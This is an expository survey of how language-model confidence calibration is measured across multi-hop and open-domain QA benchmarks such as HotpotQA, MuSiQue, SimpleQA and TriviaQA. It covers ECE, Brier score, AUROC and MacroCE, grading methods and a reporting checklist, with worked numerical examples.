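# Calibration of language-model confidence across multi-hop and open-domain question answering benchmarks

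## Confidence, calibration and the benchmarks

A language model can answer a factual question and state its confidence, the probability that its answer is correct. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Researchers measure calibration on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Much of the work uses multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, and open-domain questions, which come without a passage known to contain the answer.

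Calibration can only be judged over a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It also depends on how the experimenter obtains the confidence. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured confidence in two ways. They asked models to give a best guess with a percentage, which is verbalised confidence. They also asked a model each question 100 times and used the share of the most frequent answer as its confidence. The stated percentages were consistently too high, while the frequencies of one model, OpenAI's o1-preview, roughly matched its accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) obtains the confidence before the model answers, so it describes the model's chance of answering the question correctly, not the correctness of a particular answer.

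A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy on the same questions. Discrimination is whether its correct answers get higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model can avoid overconfidence but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

### Two invented models and ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 60% confidence each and gets six right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the four wrong answers.

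An "inflated" model also gets six of ten right, but its confidence varies:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13 points |
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 70 points |

Every confidence value is too high, but accuracy falls as confidence falls, so the order is good. Three measures separate these two properties. The notation follows *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), where $q_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, $a_i$ is the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and $N$ is the number of answers.

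Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten equal bins ($M = 10$, as in Damani and colleagues), each row of the table corresponds to one bin. The inflated model's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.23. Its average confidence is 83% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is also overconfident by 23 points on average. The two figures match only because confidence exceeds accuracy in every row. If a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, its ECE is larger than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy.

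The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

At 90%, the four correct answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 80%, the two correct answers contribute 0.04 each and the wrong one 0.64. At 70%, the two wrong answers contribute 0.49 each. The total is 2.55, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.255.

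AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{1}n_{0}}\sum_{i:\,a_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,a_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[q_i>q_j]+\tfrac12\mathbb{1}[q_i=q_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them and ties in 6, so the AUROC is $(16 + 6/2)/24 = 19/24$, or 0.79.

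| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.23 | 0.255 | 0.79 |
| Inflated, after relabelling | 0 | 0.147 | 0.79 |

The last row shows the results of replacing confidences of 90%, 80% and 70% with the observed accuracies of 80%, 67% and 0%. These results are flattering because the new labels are fitted to the same ten answers. ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves considerably, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers does not change. Relabelling cannot improve the constant model, which gives every answer the same confidence. The inflated model is therefore more useful if its confidences can be corrected, even though its original ECE and Brier score are worse. Reporting ECE alone hides this, and ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

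### The multi-hop benchmarks

Ten datasets recur in the literature. The sizes below are for the test or development split, or for the whole dataset if it has no splits. For HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, they are for the splits that *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* uses.

| Benchmark | Evaluation questions | Hops | Origin of the questions |
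|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 2, mostly | Crowd workers shown two paragraphs |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 12,576 | 2 or 4 | Templates filled from a database |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 2 to 4 | Single-hop questions joined together |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 2 | Written by hand |
| StrategyQA | 490 | 2 or more, unstated | Crowd workers shown one term |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 1 | Google searches |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 1, mostly | Trivia enthusiasts |
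| PopQA | 14,267 | 1 | Templates |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1, mostly | Paid trainers, working against GPT-4 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 1, mostly | SimpleQA, filtered |

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asked them to write a question that required both. Most of the questions depend on identifying a bridge entity. For example, to find when the singer of Radiohead was born, one must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke. Other questions compare two things, such as the number of teams two basketball players have played for, and some of these have yes-or-no answers.

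Yang and colleagues grade answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its normalised text equals the reference, and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) give the example of "President Barack Obama", which earns an F1 of 0.8 against the reference "Barack Obama". Exact match would give it 0. The calibration formulas above require each answer to be marked either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues use exact match for HotpotQA, which rejects some correct answers because they are worded differently. The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge the answers.

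Researchers disagree about how many HotpotQA questions need two hops. Yang and colleagues judged that 6 of 100 sampled questions could be answered from one paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues, citing later tests, call the dataset largely solvable without multi-hop reasoning, because a paragraph often contains only one candidate that fits the end of the question.

2WikiMultihopQA was created partly in response. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how its questions were generated by fitting linked facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, into templates. Examples include who founded the company that distributed a given film, and which of two films has the older director. A model built for single-hop questions scored 55.9 F1 on this dataset against 64.6 on HotpotQA, so shortcuts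 are rarer but still common. In 8 of 100 sampled examples, the Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact. Answers are again graded by exact match and F1, and 31.2% of them are yes or no.

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, including Natural Questions. They joined pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example, answering "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?" requires identifying Sam Nujoma and then his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. The team discarded pairs if trained models could answer the second question with the first answer masked out. Crowd workers phrased the remaining chains as 24,814 natural questions. Answers are graded by F1.

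Trivedi and colleagues' reasoning behind the filter also matters for calibration. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, it answers a $k$-hop question by getting every step right with probability at most $p^k$. For $p = 0.8$, that is 64% at two hops and 41% at four. A shortcut that skips to the last step succeeds with probability $r$, which does not shrink as the chain grows, and they wanted $r$ below $p^k$. A model whose confidence reflected only how familiar the last step looked would be roughly calibrated on single questions but badly overconfident on chains.

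Bamboogle has only 125 questions. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), its annotators read random Wikipedia articles and wrote questions that connect two unrelated facts about the topic. *OptiSet* (2026) adds that the set deliberately keeps questions that search engines tend to get wrong when queried directly, although Wikipedia holds the evidence. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 4.5 points, so a calibration gap of a few points on Bamboogle could be sampling noise.

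For StrategyQA, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, gave crowd workers a Wikipedia term and a required answer, yes or no, and asked for a question whose wording does not spell out the reasoning. To answer the title question, one has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the invention of the laptop. The dataset has 2,780 questions and is scored by accuracy. Always giving the more common answer scores 53.9% on the test set. StrategyQA differs from the other benchmarks in that a model that knows nothing should state about 50% confidence here, but close to 0% on a question that asks for a name or a date. Training a model to state 50% whenever it is unsure would therefore be right for StrategyQA but make the model wildly overconfident elsewhere.

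### The open-domain factual benchmarks

According to *REX-RAG* (2025), Natural Questions consists of over 300,000 real Google searches. Each has a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short one. TriviaQA has over 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia websites, with documents that its makers gathered afterwards from Wikipedia and the web. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) classes both as single-hop. PopQA (Mallen et al., 2022) consists of short factual questions generated from templates. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* grades answers to all three with a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

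By 2024, Wei and colleagues considered Natural Questions and TriviaQA too easy for leading models, so they built SimpleQA to be hard. A trainer wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were correct, the trainer started again. A second trainer answered the question independently, and it stayed only if the two trainers' answers matched. Based on a third trainer's check, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

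A ChatGPT classifier grades each SimpleQA response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" grade complicates calibration comparisons between models. In the original runs, GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unattempted and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%. A calibration figure computed over attempted answers would therefore cover nearly every question for GPT-4o but only about two-thirds for Claude, presumably the easier ones.

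In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found the original SimpleQA repetitive (119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities) and sometimes wrong. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and answer types, reconciled conflicting sources, and specified an acceptable range for numerical answers. Cleaning made the set easier, so they also dropped questions that three leading models all answered correctly. They intended the remaining 1,000 questions for testing models without search.

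Most of these datasets favor questions that models find hard. Yang and colleagues reserved for HotpotQA's evaluation the questions their own model could not answer with high confidence, and Geva and colleagues rejected questions that most of their models got right. This filtering alone makes a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, and 80 are correct. If half of the correct answers are removed because their questions were too easy, 40 of the remaining 60 are correct. Accuracy is then 67%, and the model looks 13 points overconfident. The effect is strongest for the models used in the filtering and should weaken for models that make different mistakes.

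### One dataset, three tests

A dataset can be both multi-hop and open-domain, because "multi-hop" describes the question and "open-domain" describes how the model gets the evidence. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines a hop as a piece of context that the answer requires. Those pieces may come with the question, mixed among distractors, or the model may have to retrieve them. MuSiQue is multi-hop reading comprehension when the model is given the 20 paragraphs supplied with each question, but it is also open-domain if the model has to use a search engine instead. Open-domain benchmarks can also include multi-hop questions. Haas and colleagues classify 7.3% of SimpleQA Verified as multi-step.

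HotpotQA allows three evidence settings, and confidence has a different job in each:

- Closed-book, the model answers from memory. Its confidence has to reflect whether it knows both facts.
- With ten supplied paragraphs (two that hold the answer and eight distractors), the facts are on the page. The remaining doubt is about finding and connecting them.
- With search, the model may never see the right paragraphs, and its confidence has to allow for that.

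When Yang and colleagues switched a baseline model from supplied paragraphs to retrieval from all of Wikipedia, its exact match fell from 45.5% to 25.2%. On the development set, it fell from 43.4% to 19.8% on bridge questions but only from 48.6% to 43.9% on comparison questions, which usually name both articles to look up. A model whose confidence stayed the same across the two settings would become about 20 points more overconfident on the same questions, and almost all of the increase would come from bridge questions.

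Retrieval does not always change accuracy. On StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues' main model scored 63.6% with no context, 63.6% with retrieved text and 70.7% with the paragraphs annotators had selected. A calibration figure labelled only "HotpotQA" or "StrategyQA" is therefore incomplete without a description of the evidence the model received. Damani and colleagues also modified HotpotQA by removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them.

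### If a correction works on one benchmark

A correction that halves a model's overconfidence on one benchmark won't necessarily halve it on another. Suppose the correction lowers every stated confidence by 15 points, which reduces overconfidence on the first benchmark from 30 points to 15. On a benchmark where the model was 60 points overconfident, it would still be 45 points overconfident, and on one where it was 10 points overconfident, it would become 5 points underconfident. A correction that teaches the model to recognise its doubtful answers might do better, provided that doubtful answers look alike on the two benchmarks.

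Damani and colleagues trained a model twice on their altered version of HotpotQA, once with a reward for correct answers only and once with the Brier score subtracted from that reward. The Brier penalty cut ECE on HotpotQA by about nine-tenths, from 0.37 to 0.03. Averaged over six datasets not used in training, it cut ECE by a little over half, from 0.46 to 0.21.

Without the penalty, accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 both on HotpotQA (63.0% and 0.37) and on average across the six other datasets (53.9% and 0.46), and AUROC is 0.50. A model that reports nearly 100% confidence in every answer would produce these figures. The model was therefore overconfident in the same way on every dataset before the correction, yet the correction removed much less of the error outside HotpotQA. The six datasets include mathematics and science questions as well as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, so with an average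 ECE of 0.21, the correction could have worked almost completely on one dataset and failed on another. Someone who wants to use the corrected model on SimpleQA needs the result for that dataset and an explanation of it.

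## Making calibration figures comparable across datasets

Suppose a model's ECE is 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.40 on HotpotQA. The model may be worse at judging its HotpotQA answers, but the experimenters may also have measured the two datasets differently. Every calibration figure depends on five choices: how to obtain the confidence, which answer to score, what the model sees when it rates that answer, how to judge correctness, and which metric to report.

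### Obtaining the confidence

The three common methods of measuring a model's confidence are verbalised confidence, agreement among repeated samples, and token confidence. Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Researchers often take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

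Different methods of estimating confidence can give very different results for the same model and questions. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods on MACE, their benchmark of 12,000 factual questions. On the questions with one correct answer, Llama-3.1-70B was right 48% of the time. Its average confidence was 95% when verbalised, 78% from token probabilities and 51% from agreement, so it was overconfident by 47, 30 or 3 points depending on the method. A comparison that used verbalised confidence on one dataset and agreement on another could therefore show a 40-point difference caused entirely by the choice of method.

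Using one method throughout removes that problem but leaves a subtler one, because some questions break a method's assumptions. Agreement assumes that a model that knows the answer will keep repeating it. MACE tests this with equal numbers of questions that have one, two, four and six correct answers. The questions come from shared templates, such as naming one person who won a given award between two years, so the difficulty stays roughly comparable. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent:

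| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Verbalised | Token | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 94.8 | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 94.7 | 76.4 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 40.2 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 92.3 | 71.0 | 35.9 |

When a question has several correct answers, accuracy rises because there are more ways to be right, but agreement falls because the correct samples are split among different answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 samples, 18 are correct, but 6 name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of 30%. For a question about the active ingredient in Tylenol, all 18 correct samples name acetaminophen, so it gets 90%.

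When questions have six correct answers instead of one, confidence measured by agreement goes from 3 points too high to 26 points too low, while verbalised confidence goes from 47 points too high to 31 points too high. Someone comparing a one-answer dataset with a six-answer one would therefore conclude that calibration got worse if they used agreement and better if they used verbalised confidence. Agreement also fell more for the larger Llama model (15 points for 70B, 6 points for 8B), probably because it knows more of the correct answers.

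Agreement is still useful for ranking answers. When Wang, Ni and colleagues mixed all four question types, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and that of token confidence from 0.81 to 0.74. This fits an earlier result in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), where agreement was better calibrated than answer likelihood on ambiguous questions. When a question has several correct answers, agreement underestimates the probability that an answer is correct, but its ranking of answers worsens no more than token confidence's does.

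### Choosing the answer to score

The confidence and the correctness grade have to refer to the same answer. This is easy to get wrong with token confidence, which can be computed for any text, including the reference answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (academic exam questions). Token confidence was 46 points lower on average when they computed it for the reference answer instead of the model's own answer, with the same prompt.

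*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) has models rate all four options of a multiple-choice question in turn. This is a good test of whether a model doubts wrong answers, but it fixes accuracy at 25% if only one option is correct. A model that gives every option 80% confidence is then 55 points overconfident, even if 80% of the answers it would choose itself are correct.

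Supplied answers cause problems for verbalised confidence too. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang found that models gave the dataset's main form 11 points more confidence than the first listed alias, although both are correct. That gap is larger than the 6 points between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The models also gave their own wrong answers about 4 points more than another model's wrong answers to the same questions, without being told who had written them. Confidence figures from a dataset where the model rates its own answers are therefore not comparable with those from a dataset where it rates answers from elsewhere.

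### What the model sees when it rates the answer

In their main experiment, Kim and Kang kept each answer, its verbalised confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured token probabilities. The bare prompt contained the question followed by "Answer:". The full prompt, which the model had originally answered, asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Average token confidence was 15% with the bare prompt and 73% with the full one.

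The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same with both prompts (0.309 and 0.308), because the full prompt replaced underconfidence with overconfidence. The full prompt gave the better ECE in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%. Choosing the prompt on an easy dataset and reusing it on a hard one could therefore make token confidence look much worse on the hard dataset than it would with the other prompt.

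Kim and Kang were mainly interested in the ECE gap, the ECE of verbalised confidence minus that of token confidence. With the bare prompt, the average size of this gap was 0.304. The table shows how far it moved, on average, when they changed one choice at a time:

| Choice | Change in ECE gap, bare prompt | Change in ECE gap, full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bare or full prompt | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| Lenient string matching or exact match | 0.181 | 0.005 |
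| All answer tokens or only the first | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| ECE estimator | 0.005 to 0.027 | 0.004 to 0.010 |

The prompt row has one value because it compares the two columns' prompts with each other. The grading row leaves out TruthfulQA, where fewer than 5% of answers pass exact match.

Changing the prompt reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in all 8 the 95% intervals supported the reversal. Most of this effect came from the instruction. Changing it changed the ECE gap by 0.175, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed the gap by 0.031. The method of computing ECE made little difference.

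The same change of prompt can also have very different effects on calibration in multiple-choice and free-text datasets. When models picked a lettered option on SciQ and MMLU instead of writing an answer, the prompt changed the ECE gap by at most 0.057 for four of the five models.

Small changes of wording seem much safer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tried ten versions of the instruction on 11 models and four datasets, and compared confidence only where the answer kept its meaning. On SciQ, the standard deviation across versions was about 1 point for verbalised confidence and about 6 for token confidence. These results are compatible with Kim and Kang's, because all ten versions asked only for a short answer. Kim and Kang also found a smaller effect when they started from such a prompt. Switching from it to the full prompt changed the ECE gap by 0.113,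 with no clear reversals.

Xia and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence varied with meaning. Answers with the same meaning got nearly the same confidence, as they should, but so did answers with different meanings. For verbalised confidence, the gap between answers with different meanings was only about 3 points larger than the gap between equivalent answers on SciQ, and 7 points larger on PopQA. For the best method on PopQA, which uses the probability that the model calls its answer true, the difference was 25 points. The researchers did not test agreement, because the test itself compares repeated samples.

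A confidence estimator can get good calibration scores without using the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated one that uses only the difficulty of each question, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A second estimator gave every answer 50% confidence, which was the average accuracy, and had an AUROC of 0.50. The difference in AUROC comes entirely from the difficulty information, so the first estimator would also fall to 0.50 on a dataset where every question is equally hard. AUROC can therefore differ between two datasets just because one mixes easy and hard questions and the other doesn't.

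The evidence in front of the model has to match as well, since accuracy on HotpotQA depends heavily on whether the passages are supplied.

### Grading the answers

Suppose a model's average confidence is 80%. If its accuracy is 55% under exact match and 65% under a language-model judge validated against human grading, it is 25 points overconfident by the first measure and 15 by the second. Lowering every confidence by 15 points would eliminate the overconfidence measured with the judge but leave 10 points under exact match.

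This would matter less for comparisons if exact match rejected the same share of correct answers everywhere, but it doesn't. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, graded the answers of five systems by hand on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table shows how many points higher accuracy was under human grading than under string matching:

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
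|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD (retrieves passages, then reads them) | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 17.0 | 8.1 |
| Bing Chat | 14.5 | 8.0 |

Only DPR + FiD was scored by exact match. For the other systems, string matching accepted any response that contained a reference answer, but it still missed more correct answers on Natural Questions. Based on GPT-4's figures, a model that was equally overconfident on both datasets would look 9 points more overconfident on Natural Questions. These systems are old, but the cause is likely to persist. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) traced more than half of the string-matching failures on an open version of Natural Questions to answers that meant the same as the reference.

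The gap between exact-match and judged accuracy can be far larger on HotpotQA. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models the passages, had them reason step by step, and graded the answers by exact match and with three judge models. Mistral 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA was 14.8% by exact match and 75.5% to 85.9% by the judges. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it was 10.1% by exact match and 46.7% to 65.7% by the judges. These gaps are probably so large because the models wrapped their answers in extra words and the team left out yes-or-no questions, which exact match handles well. A model trained to output only a name would lose much less accuracy under exact match.

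Even the judges differ by up to 10 points on HotpotQA and 19 on 2WikiMultihopQA when grading the same answers, so replacing exact match with a judge is not enough to make figures comparable. On 1,288 answers that Ho, Huang and colleagues graded by hand, human verdicts correlated at 0.85 with those of the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.65 with those of the weakest, Mistral 7B, and at 0.22 with exact match.

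Checking a judge against human graders on one dataset doesn't establish its accuracy on others. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), judges diverged from human graders on TruthfulQA but not on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where answers are usually shorter. The check can take little work. For *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the researchers read 100 graded answers from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA themselves and disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6%. With a sample that small, the true disagreement rate could easily be several points higher, so a difference of 3 or 4 points in overconfidence between two datasets would be within the grading error.

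Grading can also change how well a confidence method appears to work. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that a researcher can improve a favoured method's ranking by picking a suitable grading rule. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that a probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from a model's internal activations, held up substantially better outside its training data on SciQ when a language model graded the answers than when an automatic text-alignment score did.

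In Kim and Kang's results, exact-match grading lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average. With the full prompt, verbalised and token confidence were both too high, so stricter grading made both look worse by about the same amount, and the ECE gap between them changed by only 0.005. With the bare prompt, token confidence was mostly too low, so lower accuracy made it look better calibrated and made verbalised confidence look worse. Bad grading can therefore leave the ranking of two overconfident methods on one dataset unchanged, but it makes comparisons of overconfidence between datasets unreliable.

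### Choosing a metric when accuracy differs

Even if the two datasets get identical treatment, ECE depends on how many answers are right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, start from a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$:

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.15 on a dataset where it gets 75% of the questions right and 0.60 on one where it gets 30% right. Its Brier score rises from 0.21 on the first dataset to 0.57 on the second, while its AUROC is 0.50 on both.

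Averaged over the 11 models that Xia and colleagues tested, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA, while AUROC was almost unchanged (0.64 and 0.66). A model that gave about 95% confidence on both datasets, but answered 80% of SciQ questions and a third of PopQA questions correctly, would have roughly the same ECE and Brier scores. Much of the apparent worsening in calibration is therefore the hard-easy effect, the tendency for overconfidence to grow as questions get harder.

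Yang, Zhang and colleagues were concerned with comparisons between models on one dataset. They found that the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the larger its apparent lead in ECE tended to be (a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences). Their framework, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), repeats the comparison in three ways:

- Instance-aligned: keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
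- Distribution-aligned: keep every question, but reweight one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the other's.
- Candidate-aligned: have both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of what each of them produced.

They applied ACE to pairs of small and large models, and to models with and without extended reasoning. The model with the better raw ECE remained better on all three checks in only 28% of 120 comparisons. They recommend distribution alignment as the default, partly because it agreed with instance alignment 79% of the time.

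Only distribution alignment still works when comparing datasets, because two datasets have no questions in common. It lowers accuracy from $a_A$ to $a_B$ by weighting each correct answer by $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong answer by $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$. Suppose a model has 75% accuracy on an easy dataset and 30% on a hard one, and on both it averages 90% confidence on correct answers and 85% on wrong ones. Its average confidence is then 88.75% on the easy dataset and 86.5% on the hard one, so it is overconfident by about 14 and 57 points. The weights for the easy dataset are 0.4 for correct answers and 2.8 for wrong ones. After reweighting, the model is about 57 points overconfident on both datasets, so the original difference came entirely from accuracy.

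Reweighting can also mislead. If a model gives 75% confidence on the easy dataset and 30% on the hard one, and is right exactly that often, it is perfectly calibrated on both. After reweighting, however, it looks 45 points overconfident on the easy dataset. Reweighting can show whether the model's confidence in its right answers, or in its wrong ones, differs between the two datasets. It can't replace the raw figure, because a user who reads "90%" on a hard dataset is misled by the full 57 points, whatever the cause.

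Criticism of ECE predates current language models. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) trained a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and extracts an answer from them. They corrected its confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. They tuned the constant on Natural Questions, where ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.04. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.41 to 0.125, but this drop is weak evidence that the correction transferred. All the corrected confidences on HotpotQA were between 10% and 50%, with right and wrong answers mixed together, and a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence had an even lower ECE.

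Their alternative, MacroCE, averages the error on correct and wrong answers separately and gives the two equal weight:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-\bar q_{\text{correct}}) + \bar q_{\text{wrong}}\bigr]$$

Here $\bar q_{\text{correct}}$ and $\bar q_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidences on correct and wrong answers. The formula does not include accuracy. Lowering both averages by the same amount leaves MacroCE unchanged, and temperature scaling did little more than that, moving MacroCE on HotpotQA from 0.457 to 0.455. When Si and colleagues tuned the temperature constant on data where 90% of the answers were right and applied it to data where 10% were, the correction failed.

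MacroCE has its own bias. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time scores 0.50, the same as one that assigns 100% to every answer. The method Si and colleagues proposed does well on MacroCE by giving every answer a confidence of either 0% or 100%, and its ECE on Natural Questions is 0.33. In a study with 20 annotators, people using this method's confidences judged answers slightly better than people using temperature-scaled ones (F1 of 0.58 against 0.54). This is weak evidence against relying on ECE alone, since each condition had only five annotators. For comparing datasets, the two averages in the MacroCE formula are more useful than MacroCE itself, since they show whether the model's confidence changed or only its accuracy.

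### What to hold fixed and what to report

Kim and Kang end with a reporting checklist for comparing verbalised and token confidence. A comparison between datasets needs a somewhat different one. Hold these fixed:

- The method for obtaining confidence and the full prompt, including the text in front of the answer for token confidence and the number of samples for agreement.
- The answer the model rates, normally its own, and the answer format.
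- The evidence the model receives.
- The judge model and its instructions, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable responses.
- The ECE bins.

Report these for each dataset:

- The number of questions, the accuracy and the average confidence.
- The average confidence on correct answers and on wrong ones.
- ECE, Brier score and AUROC, with 95% intervals.
- How often the judge disagreed with a human on a sample from that dataset.
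- For agreement, how many questions have more than one correct answer.

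## How overconfident models are before any correction

Uncorrected models are usually overconfident, but many are underconfident on easy questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and the researchers used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. They kept only the questions to which all 11 models gave a usable response.

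Over their six question sets, Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. These are the averages of the 11 models on five of the sets, in percent:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school exam | 86 | 84 | 59 | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | 69 | 52 | +17 |
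| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92 | 82 | +10 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 91 | 96 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82 | 94 | −12 |

Weighting all six sets by their number of questions gives 81% and 72% instead of the reported 88% and 79%, but the gap is still 9 points.

### The hard-easy effect

A dataset can be hard for one model and easy for another, so a baseline measured on one model may not show whether another is overconfident or underconfident. On LSAT-AR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 had almost the same average confidence (81% and 82%), but Claude got 42% of the questions right and o3 got 97%. Claude was therefore overconfident by 39 percentage points, and o3 was underconfident by 15.

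Datasets also differ in subject and format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues built the sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculate the true probability from U.S. life tables.

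For the 1-year range, confidence averaged 34.2% and accuracy was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence averaged 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%. Accuracy rose by 82 points between the two ranges but confidence rose by only 46, so the models adjusted too little for the wider range being easier. Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Any signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

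The five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, adjusted their confidence much better than the other six. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one response from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a weak hard-easy effect, so memorization can't be the whole explanation. The effect also persisted when the researchers used only responses with no sign of the tables.

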